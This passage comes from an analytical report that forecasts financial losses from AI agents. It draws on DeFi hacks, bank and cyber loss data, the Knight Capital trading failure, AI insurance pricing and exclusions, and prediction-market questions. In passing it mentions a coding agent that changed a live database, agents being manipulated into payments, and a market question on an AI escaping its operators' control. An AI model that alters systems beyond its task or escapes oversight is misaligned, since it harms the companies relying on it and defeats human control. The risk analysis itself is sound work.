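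Larger collections of cyber incidents contain little information about cost. Xu and colleagues checked their list of loss types against the 10,037 validated incidents then in the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), a public collection that the telecoms company Verizon helps to run. All but one fitted at least one type, but this was an easy test because 93.1% fitted a single broad type, the exposure of private or secret data.

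The high share of data exposure may partly reflect disclosure laws. Many places require companies to report a breach of personal data, but few require them to report that they paid a fake invoice. The mix of incidents in VCDB is therefore a poor guide to the mistakes agents will make, though the database is useful for listing what can go wrong.

Insurers' results are more recent but harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest payouts relative to premiums had a ratio 29% lower, on average, than the market as a whole. They credit continuous monitoring of customers' systems. But a group defined by its low ratio would beat the market even if monitoring did nothing. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising prices.

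Cyber records fit an agent's own mistakes less well. As Zhu points out, an agent can cause a large loss without anyone breaking into a network.

### Knight Capital and fast mistakes

The best-known case of a program causing a huge loss without any theft comes from automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in a 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital. In the summer of 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. On August 1, orders meant for the new code activated that function, and the server kept buying and selling because it had no way to detect that customers' orders had already been filled.

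Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the failure, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight's loss looks more like an agent error than almost anything in the DeFi record. The program had permission to trade, and it acted faster than people could work out what was wrong. Knight's attempted repair is also a warning to companies that plan to fix a faulty agent by reverting to an older version. But an agent's mistakes are often less consistent than those of Knight's program, which repeated the same mistake exactly.

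The size of the loss depended as much on how long it took to stop the program as on the mistake itself. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, an automatic limit that stopped trading after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $51 million. The losses probably didn't build up at a constant rate, though, because Knight also lost money when it sold the shares it had bought by accident.

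No public list of automated trading failures appears to be comparable to the lists of DeFi hacks. A firm that stops a runaway program within seconds has little reason to tell anyone, so forecasters can't use the famous cases to reliably estimate how often failures happen or how large the rare, extreme losses are. Banks' collections of loss data are the best available substitute because they include system failures and execution errors, but they don't usually separate automated trading from other activities. For now, Knight is more useful as a scenario for considering how much an agent could lose per minute and how long a company would take to stop it.

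### The four histories compared

| | DeFi hacks | Bank operational losses | Cyber losses | Automated trading failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Nearly always | Sometimes | Usually | Usually none |
| Reversibility | Low, with some freezes and returns | Often good for mistaken payments | Mixed; stolen data stay stolen | Exchanges may cancel some trades |
| Public record | Very good for large thefts | Mostly confidential | Good for data breaches, poor for costs | Famous cases |
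| Size of sample | 1,075 events | More than 47,000 losses in one survey | 10,037 incidents in VCDB, mostly useful for types | A handful |
| Tail index ξ | 0.61 to 1.87 | 0.85 to 1.39 | About 1.6 | No reliable estimate |
| Closest agent losses | Thefts from agents' crypto wallets; agent-run attacks on DeFi | Agent errors; some unsanctioned actions | Manipulation of company agents; agent-run attacks on companies | Fast, repeated agent errors |

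The overlap in ξ is weak evidence that these losses work in similar ways, because unrelated phenomena can have similar values. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* also lists losses from nuclear accidents with the same range of estimates as cyber losses, and the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta has a ξ of about 1.2, well within the range for banks. Estimates for solar flares and for the number of followers of different religions are both about 1.25.

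Two kinds of loss can have the same ξ even if one happens a thousand times as often, or if a spending cap would stop only one of them. A ξ of 1.2 for agent losses would be a reason to prepare for very large losses, but it wouldn't show whether banks or wildfires were the better comparison.

### What do people pricing agent risk use?

Xu and colleagues use losses from other fields only as "anchors" for severity, not to estimate how often agents fail. They collected 31 public events, 28 of them with a dollar amount. The anchors range from $812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $2.3 billion for the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. The $2.3 billion is the company's own projection. Knight Capital's loss is the largest anchor for financial work.

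This is a sensible way to check whether a scenario is plausible, but the anchors would badly overstate the average loss. Xu and colleagues describe 14 of them individually, with a median loss of $300 million, 600 times the median DeFi loss in Bundi's data. People remember these cases because the losses were enormous. Multiplying a realistic number of agent failures by the typical anchor would therefore produce a total that is far too high.

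Trout and colleagues also use outside losses mainly to estimate severity, and prefer to estimate frequency by testing each agent directly. They note that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. They warn insurers that private collections of loss data will soon lose their value.

The objection that loss tables become outdated is strongest for data on how often losses happen. A new model may make half as many payment errors as the old one, but the cost of sending $50,000 to the wrong account doesn't change with the model. Data on the size of losses can still become outdated when companies raise spending limits or give agents access to more systems. Old losses are therefore most useful when a forecaster can express them as a cost per wrong payment or per hour of downtime.

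Zhu describes how cyber insurers relied on scenarios, exposure estimates and reinsurance before they had extensive claims data. This precedent makes early insurance for AI agents feasible, but the first prices may be wrong.

The tail affects the price too. Xu and colleagues add a charge for bad outcomes to the usual premium:

premium = (1 + margin) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

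The parameter λ sets how much of the worst-case average loss the customer pays for. For the coding agent that changed a live database, the expected loss was $6,453 and the worst-case average was $18,327. With a 5% margin, a λ of 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss.

That charge was far too small in their simulations. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and running costs in only 23.8% of the simulated periods. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but the share of simulated tasks worth insuring without extra controls fell from 78.7% to 51.5%. The simulated insurer had no capital of its own or reinsurance, so a real one would fail less often. The loss amounts were also invented, but the trade-off between safe and affordable premiums would remain with better data.

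Heavy tails make it harder to solve this problem by insuring more customers. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) recommends that anyone who must carry infinite-mean losses hold just one rather than spread the exposure over several, the opposite of normal practice. The paper uses Moscadelli's six heaviest-tailed business lines to examine whether the underlying result extends to losses with different tails, but that extension is still a conjecture. Policy limits avoid the problem by capping the insurer's loss, but the customer bears any loss above the limit.

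### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers are excluding AI losses from some policies while selling new policies that cover them. Since January 2026, standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for US insurers, have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues say regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

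New AI insurance policies offer up to $50 million of cover, about 11% of Knight Capital's loss. Some add AI cover to an existing cyber policy, while others are separate. The reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI models since 2018, mainly against models becoming less accurate as conditions change.

The most detailed map of this market comes from Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, a total of 1,430 combinations:

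| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

Leung and colleagues worked mostly from public materials such as product pages and counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it or used a broad phrase such as "AI agent failure". They warn that a count based on actual contracts would be substantially lower. The table also gives a small product the same weight as a policy that thousands of companies hold, so it doesn't show how much risk insurers have accepted.

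Even when a policy names a threat, it may cover only part of the loss. If criminals use a fake video of an executive to get a payment, one insurer's deepfake cover may pay for the response, but whether the stolen money is covered depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses one failing AI model could cause across many insured companies.

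Insurers' warnings about AI can help them sell cover. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicted that exclusions would create "repurchase demand", as companies buy back protection they used to have. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells one of the $50 million policies. A company like that benefits if customers believe agents are dangerous, as long as they also believe the danger is manageable.

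This incentive is a reason to check the warnings, but it doesn't make them false. An insurer that excludes AI also gives up the chance to charge for covering it in the original policy. Exclusions are stronger evidence that insurers feel unable to price a risk than that they expect large losses, since a cautious insurer may refuse a risk that turns out to be small. Claims under the new policies will be much better evidence of actual losses.

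### When to combine loss histories

Simply pooling the four imperfect histories would be a mistake, because the largest would dominate the forecast. If someone combined the 47,000 bank losses with Bundi's 1,075 DeFi events, banks would supply 98% of the data, even for a forecast about crypto wallets.

Combining loss histories by channel usually makes more sense than choosing one. A company could use bank data for the cost of its purchasing agents' errors, cyber data for the cost of manipulation, and DeFi data for losses from any crypto wallet the agents use. It would use tests and its own records to estimate how often each kind of loss happens, then add up the expected losses. Each loss should appear in only one channel. If a thief tricks an agent into making a payment, for example, the company shouldn't also count it as an agent error.

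The same approach can work within one channel. Bank records might show what a wrong payment typically costs, and the Knight Capital loss could serve as a scenario for the same error repeated at high speed. Pooling losses is reasonable only when they have similar causes and limits, as with payment errors at several banks with the same reporting threshold.

Adding channels together is less reliable for very bad years, because the channel with the heaviest tail produces most of the largest losses. Suppose 90% of a company's tail events have a ξ of 0.75, as in DeFi lending, and 10% have a ξ of 1.6, as in cyber losses, with a β of $100,000 for both. The cyber-like events would account for about 60% of the losses that exceed the threshold by more than $10 million, and 88% of those that exceed it by more than $100 million. A forecaster who is unsure whether the cyber comparison applies should therefore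 show the result with and without it. Averaging the two values of ξ would hide how much the result depends on that comparison.

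## What forecast does the DeFi record give?

Suppose AI agents directly control $10 billion in crypto wallets. If they lose money at the same rate as DeFi lending services, they will lose an average of about $60 million a year, and about $1.8 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year. The average is a usable rough estimate, but the bad-year figure depends mostly on how much of the money one thief could take at once.

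### From $10 billion to a yearly loss

These figures rest on five assumptions:

1. **Exposure:** the agents hold $10 billion. This is an invented round number, far above the roughly $15 million in payments that x402 has handled.
2. **Loss rate:** the agents lose the same share of their money as lending services. Bundi models an expected loss of 0.47% to 0.64% a year for the ten largest, so the forecast uses 0.6%.
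3. **Stability:** next year's rate is the average for the past six years.
4. **Concentration:** the money is as concentrated as it is in lending, where Bundi's 99.9% annual loss is 18% of deposits.
5. **Recovery:** nothing comes back.

The average loss is then $10 billion × 0.6%, or $60 million, and the bad-year loss is $10 billion × 18%, or $1.8 billion.

The 0.6% rate roughly matches the raw loss figures. Lending services lost $2.22 billion in 76 months, or about 0.53% of their current holdings per year. The same calculation for all of DeFi gives 0.59%. If DeFi held less on average over those years than it does now, the true past rate was higher.

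The choice of sector changes the forecast more. If each sector's loss rate is its past losses divided by its current holdings, annual losses on $10 billion would be $19 million at the rate for derivatives, $104 million at the rate for bridges and $153 million at the rate for decentralized exchanges. An agent that only holds money for payments may not resemble any of these sectors.

Interest rates provide another check, since depositors should want extra interest for bearing these losses. Bundi finds that depositors at the six large lending services with no reserve to cover such losses earn an average of 0.54 percentage points more than US Treasury bills pay, almost equal to the modelled loss of 0.55%. However, the extra interest ranges from 2.57 points at one service to −0.79 at another, and it also reflects demand for loans, so the match may be a coincidence.

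Losses would be below average in most years. DeFi lending had about 3.3 tail events a year, which scales to one every two years for $10 billion, so about six years in ten would have none. On the same curve, losses would exceed $100 million in roughly one year in ten.

The $1.8 billion is much less certain. The middle half of Bundi's refitted estimates would range from $320 million to $1.9 billion here, and the worst year in 100 would cost only $500 million.

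### One large pool or a million small wallets

Bundi's results for single lending services range from 34% to 81% of deposits, far above 18%. For a single $10 billion pool, that would mean losses of $3.4 billion to $8.1 billion. The lower figure, for Aave V3, is the better match because Aave V3 is only slightly larger than that pool and the share lost rises as services get smaller.

The sector figure is lower because the services are unlikely to all have their worst years at the same time. It largely reflects the size of Aave V3, so anyone who applies it to agents is assuming that one pool holds more than a sixth of the agents' money.

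A simpler model shows how much this matters. Suppose the $10 billion is split equally among some number of wallets, each with an independent 0.6% chance a year of losing everything. The average loss is $60 million however many wallets there are, but the bad year changes enormously:

| Number of wallets | Held by each | Loss in the 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
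| 100 | $100 million | $400 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $150 million |
| 10,000 | $1 million | About $85 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | About $62 million |

Bundi's 18% is close to the result for ten wallets. Agents will probably have far more wallets than that, but the forecast should depend on how many separate thefts it would take to empty them all. If one company holds the keys to a million wallets, a thief who steals those keys can empty every wallet in a single theft. So $1.8 billion may not be much too high.

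### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from $60 million and $1.8 billion and changes a single assumption in each row.

| Change | Average year | 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $1.8 billion |
| A tenth of stolen money comes back in ordinary years | $54 million | $1.8 billion |
| Attacks are 2.5 times as frequent | $150 million | About $1.9 billion |
| Spending limits hold every loss to a tenth of its size | $6 million | $180 million |
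| A shared fault has a 1% chance of emptying 40% of the wallets | $100 million | Just over $4 billion |

The recovery rate affects the forecast least. The assumed rate of one tenth is close to recent rates across crypto, and victims often recover little or nothing from the largest thefts. Even if victims recovered half the money in ordinary years, the average would fall only to $30 million.

The factor of 2.5 is the increase in TRM Labs' count of crypto hacks from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The average loss rises by the same factor if the typical theft stays the same size. But TRM's average theft, excluding Bybit, fell by about half over that period. Including that drop would lower the forecast to about $70 million. The forecast for a bad year hardly changes because in Bundi's model the largest service already loses everything, so more frequent attacks can't increase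 its loss.

Spending limits have the largest effect on both figures if thieves can't remove them. If a third of the losses come from thieves who have stolen a key that also controls the limits, the average is $24 million instead of $6 million, and the bad year could still cost $1.8 billion. A daily limit also works only if someone notices the theft. A thief who can take 10% of a wallet's original balance each day will have taken 30% after three days.

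A shared fault matters most when the money is otherwise well spread. With 1,000 equal wallets, it raises the bad-year loss from $150 million to just over $4 billion. The 40% is the largest model provider's estimated share of companies' spending, and the 1% is a guess. Limits that kept working during the fault would cut its cost from $4 billion to $400 million.

A company deciding how to protect its agents should start with limits that the agents' keys can't change. Someone forecasting bad years would learn more by finding out who holds the keys to the wallets than by refining the loss curve.

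### Where the method fails for office agents

The same steps don't work for agents that answer customers, edit files or pay invoices, because there is no public balance to use in the first step. Suppose there are a million such agents. If one in 1,000 has a $1,000 loss each year, the total is $1 million. If one in ten has a $100,000 loss, the total is $10 billion. Neither pair of inputs is absurd, but the totals differ by a factor of 10,000.

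Existing surveys do little to narrow the forecast. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The survey doesn't give a loss rate per agent, because it counts insurance professionals, each of whom may have hundreds of clients.

The background text for *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, cites a survey by the accounting firm EY. Nearly every company surveyed had reportedly lost money through AI-related incidents, with average damages above $4.4 million per event. An AI wrote this summary of the survey. Even if the summary is accurate, it covers every kind of AI and doesn't give the number of events.

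Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results and usage records, which could supply the missing figures for frequency and exposure. Deliberate attempts to break an agent could show the worst loss it could plausibly cause. Model providers already hold many of the usage records. Until providers share them, a forecast for one company based on its own logs is more credible than a forecast for all office agents.

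### Would past losses have predicted the next year?

A simple test of the reference class is to forecast each of Beyer's yearly totals as the average of all the earlier totals, starting from 2022.

| Year | Forecast ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.91 | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 2.10 | 1.08 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 1.76 | 2.36 | 0.7 |
| 2025 without Bybit | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
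| 2026 | 1.91 | At least 7.3 | At most 0.3 |

The forecast for 2025 looks respectable only because of the Bybit theft. Counting that theft, the forecast was about a quarter below actual losses, but it was nearly double the losses if Bybit is excluded.

Beyer's data end in March 2026, so the last row adds TRM's $972 million for the first half of the year to the $6.3 billion taken from Binance in October. Excluding Binance, if losses in the second half matched those in the first, the 2026 total would be about $1.9 billion, almost exactly the forecast.

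A forecast based on the first quarter of 2026 would have been worse than one based on the long-term average. Beyer counts $130 million of losses that quarter, a pace of about $520 million a year. In April, thieves took more than that annual figure from KelpDAO and Drift alone.

The number of incidents is easier to predict. The same method forecasts 46 for 2023, about 50 for 2024 and 48 for 2025. The actual counts were 53, 45 and 59, so all three forecasts are within 20%. But Beyer's source is a news site, which may cover a similar number of hacks each year regardless of how many occur. TRM's count, which includes many small hacks, more than doubled in a year.

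Bybit and Binance are exchanges, so a forecast for DeFi alone would exclude both thefts, but excluding them doesn't make the forecast reliable. Immunefi put DeFi's losses at $680 million for all of 2025, while the ack3 dataset records $940 million for the first half of 2026.

Averages over longer periods are steadier. The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* reports Immunefi's wider count, with $11.9 billion lost in five years, $4.67 billion of it in 2024 and 2025. Losses therefore averaged $2.4 billion a year in the first three years and $2.3 billion in the last two. But the two averages are this close only because of the Bybit hack, without which the second would be about $1.6 billion.

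The choice of list matters as much as the choice of years. Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* puts 2025 losses at about $4 billion, compared with Beyer's $2.36 billion. A forecast of $1.76 billion is 25% below Beyer's total and 56% below Hacken's.

A range would have done better than a single number. If yearly totals follow a lognormal distribution, Beyer's first three years give an 80% range of $0.5 billion to $5.0 billion for 2025, which includes the actual total. Adding 2025 gives a range of $0.7 billion to $4.2 billion for 2026, but the actual figure falls far outside it. An 80% range should miss one year in five, so one miss in two forecasts proves little. Still, four years of data are too few to estimate how high losses can go in a bad year.

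### Published forecasts and scenarios

The largest figure in circulation comes from a scenario in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage. Trout and colleagues write that such a catastrophe could cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output. They give no probability for it, and Rosanes points out that it is not a forecast.

The step from $100 billion to several trillion is the weaker part. Trout and colleagues base it on models of cyber catastrophes and on the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism. By their figures, those attacks cost about $56 billion in lives and property and $150 billion in total, or 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion would become $270 billion. Trout and colleagues add that the damage from the attacks could have been considerably worse if the US government hadn't stepped in.

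The same study includes an estimate that poor insurance could cost the US economy $200 billion over ten years. That figure is growth the economy would miss because companies would adopt AI more slowly, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of losses caused by agents.

The closest thing to a published forecast of yearly losses covers cybercrime. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts' median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

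The $24 billion gap is a rough measure of what faster AI progress would add, although slow progress could also add to losses. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 27% a year, and six more years at that rate would bring them to about $87 billion. Both forecasts are lower than that, so the experts seem to expect growth to slow even if AI improves quickly. Much of this money is lost to fraud against ordinary people, so the figures provide little evidence about companies' own agents.

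Other surveys and markets ask for the chance of a single very harmful event:

- The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050. The chance by 2031 was one in four, or about 16% if that figure assumes that such an event happens at some point.
- Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. More than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify, and so would more than a million deaths.
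- Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The forecasting site's users gave an 80% chance in January 2025. In October 2025 Metaculus still showed 80%, along with a 40% chance of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.
- Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* stood at 34% for 2026 and 71% for 2030 in July 2025.
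- The Manifold question on loss of control asks whether an AI system will escape its operators' control and cause over $100 million in damage in 2026. It stood at 25% in May 2026, with only 26 traders.

These estimates are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks in the MIT and Queensland survey were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the 85%, but the other panel gave a 25% chance to an event that needs only 50 deaths. Metaculus users gave a 40% chance to a more extreme event. Only 41 people had answered the Metaculus question, and its wording differs from the panel's, so neither number deserves much weight.

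Most of these questions also combine deaths with financial losses. A plane crash that killed 100 people could resolve the Metaculus question as "yes" without any agent losing a dollar, so the 80% forecast covers more than the chance of a $1 billion financial loss.

The rules on what counts differ too. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that Manifold's $1 billion question counts only direct damage, not a fall in a company's share price. The $100 million question includes economic harm from market disruptions. Its background mentions a wrong chatbot answer that cut a company's value by $100 billion, a loss the $1 billion question would exclude. The $100 million question excludes human misuse of AI, so the Binance theft should not count towards it.

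### How to state the forecast

A forecast of agent losses needs a defined set of agents, a period, a source for the amounts and the date it was made. For agents' wallets, a forecaster could publish a list of addresses on January 1 and count every unauthorized transfer from them until December 31. The forecaster should specify whether losses are counted before or after recoveries, and value stolen tokens at the price just before the theft. They should also decide in advance whether to count a theft when an agent was involved in only one step.

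Stating the loss as a share of the money held avoids having to guess how quickly agents' wallets will grow. In the worked example, roughly one year in ten would lose more than $100 million, or 1% of holdings. If attacks were 2.5 times as frequent and just as large, the chance would be a little over 20%. A forecaster unsure which rate will apply could write:

> As of December 5, 2026, there is a 15% chance that the listed wallets will lose more than 1% of their average holdings to unauthorized transfers during 2027, before subtracting any recovered funds.

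The Brier score is a common way to grade such a forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated chance and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 15% forecast scores 0.02 if the loss stays below 1% and 0.72 if it doesn't. One result shows very little, but an average over many forecasts shows whether the events someone gives a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

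A range needs a different rule, the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. For Beyer's 2025 total of $2.36 billion, a range of $0.5 billion to $5.0 billion scores 4.5. A range of $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion scores 5.9 because the total is $0.56 billion above it. If the total had been $1.7 billion, the narrower range would have scored only 0.3.

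No scoring rule can test the $1.8 billion figure in a useful time. If a loss that large had exactly a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a century would pass without one about 90% of the time. A forecaster who publishes the figure should also publish forecast losses for the worst year in five and the worst year in ten, because forecasters could begin to check those against a few years of results from many groups of wallets.
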